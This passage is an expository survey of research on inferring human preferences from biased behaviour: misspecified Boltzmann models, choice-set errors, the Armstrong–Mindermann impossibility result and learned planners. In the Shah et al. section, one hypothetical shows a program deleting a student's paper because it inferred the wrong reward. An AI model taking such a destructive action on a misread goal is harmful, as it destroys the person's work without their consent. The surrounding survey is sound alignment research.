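Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove a worst-case result. If actions are continuous, then for any recorded data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the model but whose reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value (Theorem 2).

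Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are rewarding if a parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers if it is near 0. The person picks 1, so the observer infers that θ is near 1. But θ is actually near 0, and the person picked 1 because they greatly overestimate the value of a tiny interval around it. The interval can be as narrow as we like, so the bias hardly changes the overall probabilities. They consider such cases unlikely, since the bias has to affect exactly the observed actions.

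Their main result, Theorem 3, bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters:

squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions under the true reward, over the states the person visits. The theorem requires the log-probability of an action, as a function of the reward parameters, to have a curvature of at least c everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity. It also requires a single reward to fit best.

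Suppose the data are unlimited. Under the true reward, the model's average log-probability is lower than that of a perfect description of the person by D. The fitted reward gives an average at least as high as the true reward does, but no higher than a perfect description does, so the two rewards' averages differ by at most D. Strong log-concavity means that a reward at distance d from the best fit has an average at least (c/2)d² lower. If d is the true reward's distance from the best fit, then (c/2)d² can't exceed D. A finite record adds ordinary sampling error.

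Suppose the driver's true gap is 2.2, but she takes the motorway on 80% of evenings rather than the 90% the model predicts. D is then 0.044. At β = 1, the curvature for a two-way choice is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the motorway, so c is 0.09 over the relevant range. The bound on the squared error, 2D/c, is 0.99. The actual squared error is 0.66, because the inferred gap is 1.39. For a driver with a gap of 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the multiplier 2/c rises from 22 to 300. The bound is therefore weak for people who rarely deviate from their best option.

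Hong and colleagues also bound D when the person is wrong about the environment or discounts future rewards differently from the model. These bounds grow in proportion to the error, but they are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.88 and 0.9, the bound on D is 13, which means the model's probability for a typical choice could be hundreds of thousands of times too low.

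*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* raises three objections to this analysis. First, the analysis assumes a unique best fit, but usually many rewards fit equally well. Second, squared distance is a poor measure, because doubling a reward changes its parameters but not its ranking of policies, while two tiny opposite rewards are close together even though they rank policies in reverse order. Third, Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity holds under typical circumstances.

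The second objection explains most of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results. A driver with a gap of 0.01 and one with a gap of −0.01 have almost the same reward by Hong and colleagues' measure, squared distance, but opposite rewards by Skalse and Abate's. Squared distance is informative if the features and their scale are fixed and the analyst wants to know roughly what a minute is worth. Skalse and Abate's measure suits an analyst who will give the reward to a program to maximise.

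Hong and colleagues give a simple case where log-concavity fails. On a 3 × 3 grid, moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. It is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who keeps moving up could therefore have a very low θ or a very high one, and a small error in the model could switch the inferred value from one to the other. Ordinary planning problems have this structure whenever an action can be attractive for two different reasons.

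Their experiments tested whether such failures are common. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a distant goal and a nearer but less valuable stopping point. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted future rewards too heavily. In a spacecraft-landing game, the unknown parameter was the landing pad's position, and the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning. In every case, small differences in behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward.

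They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and cloned a policy from all of their flights. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this cloned policy into a near-optimal model of the player, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

This test is favourable to the hypothesis, because the blend moved the model straight towards the policy that counted as the truth. A real improvement to a model might correct one bias and leave another. Suppose the driver who thinks jams occur 10% of the time also weighs them 2.5 times as heavily as she would on reflection. The two biases cancel, so the plain Boltzmann model infers the correct cost of 20. If the analyst adjusts the model only for her mistaken belief about the frequency, the inferred cost rises to 50. Theorem 3 allows for this, since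 D measures how well a model predicts choices under the true reward, not how realistic its psychology is. This also means that an analyst who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate D.

### Biased demonstrators in simulation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage by simulating people with known rewards and known biases. They started from the Bellman equation for a perfect chooser:

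V(s) = max Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Each bias changes one part of the equation, and a parameter controls its strength:

| Bias | Change to the equation | What it would mean for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards better actions | She sometimes takes the slower road |
| Illusion of control | Raises each transition probability to the power n, then rescales | At n = 2, she treats a 25% chance of a jam as 10% |
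| Optimism | Shifts probability towards better outcomes | She expects a clear road because she would like one |
| Prospect bias | Compresses large gains and losses, and multiplies losses by a constant | A 40-minute delay feels less than twice as bad as a 20-minute one |
| Extremal bias | Gives extra weight to the highest reward along the way | She judges a journey mainly by its best moment |
| Myopia | Lowers γ, or looks only a few steps ahead | She ignores a jam beyond the next junction |

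They also simulated hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

The main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, so errors couldn't come from a poor fitting algorithm. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the final probability the observer gave to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and an observer that starts with all 64 candidates equally likely and learns nothing scores 4.16.

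When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a myopic person on a grid heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

An observer that knew the exact bias often learned more from a biased person than it could have from a perfect chooser. This happened for at least one strength of every bias except the prospect bias. With 30 steps of behaviour, the most informative demonstrators were optimists, followed by people with an n of 0.1, who treat all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then Boltzmann-rational people with a β of 10.

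A perfect chooser's actions can reveal little about their reward, because the same action is best under many rewards. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated driver whose reward could be any of four candidates. A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two cars, so the log loss for inferring the reward was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 from guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the reward put a high weight on speed. This reduced the log loss to 0.690, about as good as narrowing four candidates down to two.

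The fixed β of 10 largely explains why assuming Boltzmann rationality does harm here, while Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β improves inference for some biased people. Suppose a mistaken choice is worse by 0.5 under the true reward and better by 0.5 under a false one. At β = 10, each such choice favours the false reward by 148 to 1, and three of them favour it by over three million to one. At β = 0.1, three choices favour it by only 1.16 to 1. At β = 0 the observer learns nothing from the behaviour, so the best β always does at least as well as ignoring it.

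A lower β slows the false inference but doesn't reverse it. At β = 0.1, a hundred such choices again favour the false reward by 148 to 1. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' other finding, that an observer who knew the exact bias often did much better than one who only fitted β.

Chan and colleagues found that the observer needn't know the bias exactly. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one form of myopia (a low γ or a short planning horizon) for the other also gave better results than the Boltzmann assumption. However, each simulated person had only one bias, and the observer knew which type to assume. Real people have several biases at once, and the observer isn't told which ones.

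### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen option with all the others, so the analyst has to know what the others were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

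The error in the inferred preferences depends on how the analyst's list of options differs from the person's. Suppose a driver knows two routes home, a motorway that takes 16 minutes and back streets that take 25, and always takes the motorway. She hasn't heard of a new tunnel that takes 12 minutes or a new bypass that takes 13. If the analyst lists all four routes, her travel time is close to the average, and the best-fitting weight on each minute is about −0.02 at β = 1, so she seems hardly to care about time. If the analyst also overlooks the back streets, she appears always to choose the slowest of three routes, and the fitted reward implies that she prefers longer drives.

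Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, according to whether the person has access to the best option and whether the robot's list is too short, too long, or wrong in both directions. They simulated 24 cases of each class on grids with patches of lava, where the robot had to infer the penalty for lava and the value of each step. They measured regret, the true reward lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. Median regret was zero in every class, so the typical error didn't change what the robot did.

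The exception was the class that contains the driver with the tunnel, the bypass and the overlooked back streets. In this class, the best option is missing from the person's list, and each list contains something the other lacks. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of the true reward. The highest regret in this class was about ten times the highest in the two most similar classes.

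Freedman and colleagues also prove that some choice-set errors cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and each list is equally likely to be mistaken for the other, the expected regret is zero. Real errors are probably less symmetrical, because an analyst with a complete map will more often include a route the driver has never heard of than leave out one she uses.

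In a separate test, a more natural error led to a high regret of 0.67. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered one path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal.

If the person ever takes an option missing from the analyst's list, the analyst can easily tell that the list is wrong, as one evening on the back streets would show for the list of three routes. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot switch to a safe default policy when it observes such an "impossible" choice. The person's choices don't reveal that they have never noticed an option, because someone who doesn't know about the tunnel makes the same choices as someone who dislikes it.

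### Four checks

The easiest check uses data the analyst already has. The analyst sets aside every trip through a few junctions and fits the reward to the rest. The analyst then trains a cloned policy on half of the held-out trips and compares the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the other half. The clone's score shows how predictable the driver is at those junctions. If she takes one road 90% of the time, and the clone has learned this while the reward model predicts 50%, the clone's log-probability is higher by an average of about 0.37 nats per choice. Over 20 trips, that gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,600 to 1 in favour of the clone.

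Setting aside whole junctions instead of random evenings is important because an unrestricted reward matches the clone wherever it has data. A gap in the scores can also come from a missing feature or too little data, so it justifies investigating but doesn't prove a mistake. A close match doesn't rule out a mistake either. The driver who underestimates jams would pass, because a penalty of 8 predicts her choices at every junction where the chance of a jam is 25%.

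Varying the situation can reveal the driver's mistake. If she has an illusion of control with n = 2, she treats a 25% chance of a jam as 10%, a 40% chance as 31% and a 50% chance as 50%. The inferred penalty for a jam then rises from 8 to 15 to 20 as the roads get busier, whereas a correct model would give the same penalty each time. An analyst who suspects that she discounts future delays too steeply can vary how far ahead a delay lies and check whether its inferred penalty shrinks with distance.

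This check misses mistakes that scale the probability by a constant factor. If the driver always multiplies the chance of a jam by 0.4, the inferred penalty for a jam stays at 8 however busy the roads are. A change in the penalty could also reflect a real preference, since jams may bother her more on days when they are common. Changing what she knows while leaving the roads the same is often more revealing. If a sign at the junction shows the true chance of a jam and she starts to avoid the motorway, her earlier choices probably reflected a false belief.

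With data from several situations, the analyst can also fit β separately in each and look for places where it falls sharply. Suppose the driver's choices fit β = 1 across most of the town, but at one junction, on 70% of evenings, she takes a road whose reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. The best-fitting β there is −0.85, or zero if the procedure doesn't allow negative values. A value near zero means that the reward fitted elsewhere doesn't help to predict her choices at this junction, and a negative value means that she tends to choose the road with the lower reward.

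The check works only if a small reward class and data from other places fix the scale of the reward. Otherwise, the fitting procedure can change the reward at that junction and leave β unchanged. A low β can also come from a confusing layout or a missing feature. A stable β is weak reassurance, because the severely myopic people in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations had a stable β and the observer still inferred their rewards incorrectly.

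The remaining check is to ask the person. Freedman and colleagues suggest doing this to verify the choice set. Asking "Did you know about the tunnel?" can settle what years of driving records can't. The analyst can also ask the driver how often she thinks the motorway jams, or show her what the fitted reward would make a program do and ask whether she would want that. It makes sense to ask these questions last, because the other checks show which few choices are worth asking about.

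People's answers can be wrong too. The driver may not know why she avoids a road and may invent a sensible reason for a habit. Asking can also change the behaviour, since a man is less likely to forget a delay the next morning if an analyst has asked him about it. If the driver replies that jams don't bother her much, she may be relying on the same underestimate that led her onto the motorway.

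## Modelling the mistakes themselves

Suppose the commuter confirms that he keeps taking the turning because he forgets about the delay. A program that had only learned to predict him would still take the turning nine mornings out of ten. To do better, it needs a model of his error that shows which behaviour to copy and which to correct. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that building this model is the central difficulty in inferring what people want, and that no amount of behavioural data can supply it.

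### Why prediction is not enough

Christiano sets practical obstacles aside by granting the observer unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

All models that reproduce the whole table predict equally well, so researchers can't choose between them by predictive accuracy, as they normally would. A program that follows the table exactly can only mimic the person. To do better than the person, it needs a model of their errors, because only that model specifies what the program should do differently.

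Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would be enough for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects the question may have no well-defined answer, since human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. This doubt matters less for modest uses. An assistant that only has to help the commuter avoid the delay needs to know whether he takes that turning by mistake, but it doesn't need a theory of all his values.

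### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated the difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns R into a policy π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's skills, false beliefs and biases. The Boltzmann formula is one possible planner. The observer sees only π and must infer both p and R.

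Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. To prove it, they choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. For a commuter who always takes the turning, the possible explanations include these:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about him |
|---|---|---|
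| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | He wants to do anything else and always fails |
| His real planner, with the sign of the reward reversed first | The negative of his real reward | He loves delays, hates coins and is bad at getting what he wants |

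Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The second resembles the log-policy reward.

Even data from many environments can't rule out the last pair, in which the signs of both the planner and the reward are reversed. If the real planner and reward produce the right behaviour in every environment, the reversed pair does too, because the two changes of sign always cancel. Observing someone in two different environments can identify their reward up to a constant if they follow the maximum causal entropy model, but no number of environments is enough if the planner is unknown.

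An assistant can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) showing that, for any policy the assistant follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible.

The two readings of the Boltzmann formula also differ in their choice of planner. The economists whom Rawat and Rust describe assume a planner that makes no mistakes and model the variation in behaviour as part of the reward, while someone who treats the variation as error models it as part of the planner.

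### Whether simplicity can decide

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't solve the problem when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

The shortest program that encodes a planner and reward fitting the behaviour can be extended to produce the policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the shortest program has a million bits and the extra code takes 200, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore always almost as simple as the simplest explanation.

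However, a degenerate pair can be almost as short as the shortest pair and still be far less probable. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 200 bits is a factor of 2²⁰⁰. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, such a prior would overwhelmingly favour it over the degenerate ones. The conclusion therefore also requires the reasonable pair to be much longer than the shortest one, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but label a conjecture.

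They give three reasons for believing it. A reasonable pair has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions, so a pair that matches one set of judgements must contain information that the behaviour doesn't. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, without success.

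These reasons are suggestive but not conclusive. A reasonable pair may be very long and still be the shortest description of the behaviour, because the behaviour is also complicated. But if the brain has no separate parts for wanting and planning, as Christiano's description suggests, there is little reason to expect the shortest description to divide neatly into a reward and a planner.

The case is stronger for the reversed pair because a program that maximises is the same length as one that minimises, and −4.6 takes as much space as 4.6. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore doesn't settle whether the commuter avoids delays competently or seeks them incompetently.

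Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the pair with zero reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the made-to-measure reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could meet this requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

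### What extra assumptions can settle

People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observed behaviour or a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think the natural next step is to find a small set of them.

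One modest assumption is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the reversed pair, along with the planner that always picks the worst action. But it doesn't explain why the man turned, because he is mostly competent under either explanation: he may avoid delays 99% of the time but have forgotten this one, or he may have accepted it to pass a friend's house.

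Asking a person why he acted as he did helps only if the observer assumes that he is sincere and knows his own reasons. His answer is also behaviour, and Christiano's complete table already includes what he would say to any question. A planner that ignores the reward can reproduce his answers as easily as his walk to work. It is often reasonable to assume sincerity and self-knowledge, but that assumption comes from knowledge about people in general, not from the record of his behaviour.

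Another possibility is to look inside the decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has four tens. Both rewards lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites. If we could see whether her algorithm uses the cards or Bob's behaviour, we could tell which she wants. But we would also have to know what each part of the algorithm stands for, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

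### Building in a known bias

The most direct way to add an assumption is to write a particular bias into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking well and still be wrong about what the person values.

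Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the bias. Suppose a woman's walk to a café takes her past a doughnut shop. The doughnut is worth 10 when she gets it and −8 a step later, so 2 in total. The café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 a step later, so 8 in total. At the start of her walk, the shop is three steps away and the café five. With k = 1, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 to her and the café 2/6 + 6/7 = 1.2, so she sets off for the café. At the shop's door, the doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, now two steps away, 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.2, so she goes in.

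Evans and colleagues call her naive if she doesn't foresee this change of mind. A sophisticated person with the same discounting foresees it and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. Their program models naive, sophisticated and unbiased people, each with Boltzmann noise and possibly with false beliefs about which places are open. It then calculates the joint probability of the preferences, beliefs and biases given the observed walks.

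In one test, the program was given three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the vegetarian café after a detour. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the walk to the café as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% inferred a preference for the café.

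The 54% figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is also compatible with an even split. The people's explanations are better evidence. In a separate experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice gave their highest ratings to the explanations that the walker had given in to temptation or had avoided it. Without that background, and without being told that the walker knew which places were open, people favoured two kinds of explanation for the same walk, false beliefs and ordinary preferences, and so did the program.

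These comparisons test whether the program's judgements resemble human ones, not whether either is correct. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for further work. Agreement is still useful for an assistant meant to interpret people as other people would, since it suggests that the program has captured some of the normative assumptions people share.

The program's conclusions also depend on its small reward class. Rewards in this class depend only on where the person eats, so the program must explain a detour by temptation, false beliefs or noise. An unrestricted reward class could already explain the detour as a liking for that street. Adding a bias would then give the program another way to explain the same walks, without new evidence for choosing between the explanations.

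Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after working late into the night. The student underestimated the work. A model that allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and a program that acted on that inference might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

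### Fixing the reward to find the error

When the observer already knows what someone wants in a situation, the planner is the only unknown. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses such situations to estimate people's false beliefs about what their actions do.

For example, the analyst inferred from the ordinary choices of the driver who underestimates the chance of a jam that a jam costs her 8 instead of 20. Suppose the analyst instead pays her for a few weeks to get home as fast as possible, with each minute costing her 1, so that the analyst knows a jam costs her 20. If she takes the motorway on 99.3% of evenings, the analyst can infer a Q of −12.8, and from that that she believes the chance of a jam is 10%. The analyst can then use this belief to interpret what she does on ordinary evenings.

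Reddy and colleagues do the same for more complicated tasks. They write T(s′|s,a) for the transition probabilities that the person believes in, and assume that the person follows the maximum causal entropy model under T. The fitting procedure learns T together with a soft Q-function for each training task by minimising

−Σ ln π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²

Here δ(s,a) is the difference between Q(s,a) and the value the soft Bellman equation gives for T and the task's known reward. The first term favours accurate predictions of the person's actions, and the second forces the Q-values to be consistent with T. The constant ρ sets the balance between them.

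Knowing the reward on a single task is not enough to identify the person's beliefs. If the task is to reach a goal, anything the person does can be explained by supposing they believe that every action leads to the best possible next state. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's behaviour on all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T so that the person may be wrong about which action has which effect, but not about which effects are possible. In a simulated grid world, both measures made the learned beliefs more accurate. With these beliefs, inverse reinforcement learning recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrators, but it failed to do so when the demonstrators were assumed to know the true transitions.

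They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learned beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The program used these beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go next and chose an action that would really lead there, a correction that imitation could not provide.

The extra information comes entirely from the known rewards. Reddy and colleagues note that learning the right beliefs usually becomes too difficult when the rewards are also unknown. The method also assumes that people's beliefs stay fixed and carry over to the tasks where their rewards are unknown. This assumption is more plausible for a person's beliefs about the controls of a familiar machine than for the beliefs of a driver who is paid to hurry.

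*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) generalises the idea of fixing one part of the explanation to learn another. The analyst chooses a family of planners and divides its parameters into those to impose and those to learn. Fitting then finds the member of the family whose behaviour is closest to what people did. Most earlier methods are special cases, including standard inverse reinforcement learning, which imposes nearly perfect planning and learns the reward.

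Their own example, inverse bounded rational control, does the opposite, since it can impose what a decision is worth and learn how the person falls short of the ideal. The planner maximises expected reward minus three penalties, for departing from default decisions, from default beliefs about the environment, and from default ways of updating beliefs. The first resembles the penalty on deliberation in Ortega and Braun's derivation of the Boltzmann formula. The fitted penalties are meant to describe features such as how flexible someone's decisions are or how optimistic their beliefs.

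For the commuter, we could keep the values inferred from his other choices, 1.0 for a coin and −4.6 for a delay, and add a single parameter for how much of the delay he takes into account at the turning. If he considers all of it, he should take the turning 2.7% of the time. If he forgets it completely, the turning is worth 1.0 to him and he should take it 73% of the time. He actually takes it 90% of the time, so forgetting explains 4.6 of the unexplained value of 5.8 and leaves 1.2. Perhaps the turning has become a habit, or perhaps he also likes the street.

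An error model this small is useful because, like a small reward class, it can fail to fit the data. But even a perfect fit would describe the commuter's errors only relative to the values the analyst imposed. A hospital can use such a model to compare its doctors' decisions with an agreed standard, but not to work out what the standard should be.

### Learning the whole planner

Known rewards also make it possible to learn a person's planner without specifying any bias. Shah and colleagues tested this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. Their simulated demonstrators navigated 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some planned perfectly. Others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann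 noise.

One method trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then froze it and searched for the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. A second method, which used no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate simulated perfect planners. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrators' behaviour, assuming the demonstrators were close to optimal. For comparison, Shah and colleagues used networks trained to plan perfectly or Boltzmann-rationally, and an exact planning algorithm that assumes nearly perfect choice.

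They measured how much of the greatest possible reward a program earned when it planned perfectly with the inferred reward. The table averages their results over the six types of demonstrator without noise and the six with it:

| Planner used to infer the reward | Without noise | With Boltzmann noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning and adapts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
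| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Exact algorithm | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Network that adapts from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming one, but most of the gain came from adapting to the amount of noise. When the demonstrators had no noise, a network trained on 7,000 known rewards did no better than one that assumed perfect planning. With noise, the network trained on known rewards did much better than the Boltzmann network only for the hyperbolic discounters, earning about 99% of the possible reward compared with about 76%. It did slightly worse than the Boltzmann network for noisy overconfident demonstrators.

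Shah and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the network, which only approximates planning. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, the exact algorithm led to 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. They conclude that the gain from learning biases was much smaller than the loss from giving up exact planning. That holds for demonstrators without noise, but the exact algorithm did so badly with noisy ones that its overall average was lower. The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit of learning biases, because a program can earn nearly all of the reward if it identifies the best square, and many biased demonstrators still reach that square.

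The network with the random start is the clearest experimental illustration of the impossibility result. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted a perfect planner's actions 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the network that started from perfect planning, yet its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The other network inferred better rewards because it started from the assumption that people are close to optimal, which it could not have learned from the demonstrations alone.

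Both methods also assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks. The tests used only simulated demonstrators and drew on thousands of policies, far more than anyone could collect from one commuter.

### Errors that change with experience

The models so far treat a person's planner as fixed, but people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer watching someone who is still finding out which actions are rewarding. The observer sees only the learner's actions, not the rewards the learner sees.

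They first assume only that the learner has no regret, meaning that the average reward lost per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by treating the learner's latest action in each state as the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is. A learner who settles on the motorway will eventually stop using the back streets, whether they seem slightly worse or terrible.

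The observer can learn more if the learner remains noisy. In the second model, the learner applies the Boltzmann formula to estimates that gradually approach the true values, and the observer infers the values from how often the learner has taken each action. Suppose the driver is new to the town. For ten evenings she thinks the two routes are equally good, and after that she knows the true gap of 2.2. After 100 evenings, she has taken the motorway about 86% of the time, so at β = 1 the inferred gap is 1.8. After 1,000 evenings, the share is 89.6% and the inferred gap is 2.15. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error in the inferred values shrinks towards zero as the observer sees more actions, if the observer knows β and the sum of the values.

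This model resolves the ambiguity by assuming that mistakes disappear. It gives an observer good reason to discount someone's early choices, but it doesn't help with the commuter, whose mistake has persisted through years of practice. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some mistakes can last forever. They model a person with confirmation bias who, when expecting a good outcome, tends to perceive a bad one as good. Under certain conditions on the person's initial beliefs, this person has a positive probability of picking an inferior option every time and becoming ever more certain that it is good.

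### Errors that change with the situation

How far ahead a person plans can also vary from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models this variation using recordings of 52 people in a simulated pedestrian crossing and 47 in a driving game. Its method extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward function as well as a policy.

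The method learns one reward and several policies. In the crossing task, the policies add up the reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and each uses its own estimate of the reward after that. In the driving game, they look between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. Another network, the router, learns how much weight to give each policy in each state. The weights might show, for example, that people look less far ahead when a car is close.

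On episodes that Kim and colleagues held out of training, the method's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for standard AIRL. In the driving game, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. This is good evidence that the extra flexibility captures a real regularity in how people act, not only accidents of the training data.

The result is much weaker evidence about what people want. The new method's reward was consistent with the one from standard AIRL, so the gain was mainly in imitation. The recordings also don't include anyone's planning depth, so the router infers it from the same actions used to infer the reward. A person who seems to look only two steps ahead may instead care less about what comes later. The method separates these two explanations by assuming that one reward applies at every depth.

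Kim and colleagues found that measures of the inferred depth correlated with people's anxiety and motor impulsivity, as reported in questionnaires. This is some outside evidence for the depths, since the correlation would be surprising if they were arbitrary. But it doesn't establish that they are right, because anxious people may also have different preferences about crossing a road. The Boltzmann policy distribution, which learns people's habits in Overcooked, avoids this ambiguity only because the game supplies the reward.

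### Intervening to expose a bias

The observer can change what happens to the person instead of making more assumptions. Biechy and colleagues first show why this may be necessary. They consider someone who repeatedly chooses between options that can succeed or fail and learns from the results. The observer sees only the choices.

Suppose a driver remembers half of her slow trips as quick. If one road is quick 60% of the time and another 40%, she remembers 80% of her trips on the first and 70% on the second as quick. An unbiased driver with the same initial beliefs, in a town where the roads really are quick 80% and 70% of the time, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using only the choices can do better than guessing which driver made them, however many choices it has. Traffic statistics would help an observer, because they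 show which town the driver is in.

One proposed way to detect confirmation bias is to make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person learns from the failures and stops choosing the option, while a biased person explains them away and keeps choosing it. Under the theorem's conditions, after enough failures, a single later choice is enough to identify the bias with any required reliability.

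The conditions are demanding because the biased person must already be so confident that they notice almost no failures. In one version of the model, the chance of noticing a failure is the square of the probability the person assigned to it beforehand. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% would require a driver with this bias to be as confident as someone who had counted 120 quick trips and one slow one. An unbiased driver with that record would need 119 slow trips in a row before she expected the road to be slow half the time. Shorter tests may work in practice, but few people would volunteer for a test that made them late every evening for months.

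The test also misses some biases. If a driver fails to notice half of her quick trips but remembers every slow one correctly, a run of slow trips looks the same to her as to an unbiased driver. The observer would have to intervene on her quick trips instead, and would only know to do so if they suspected this bias.

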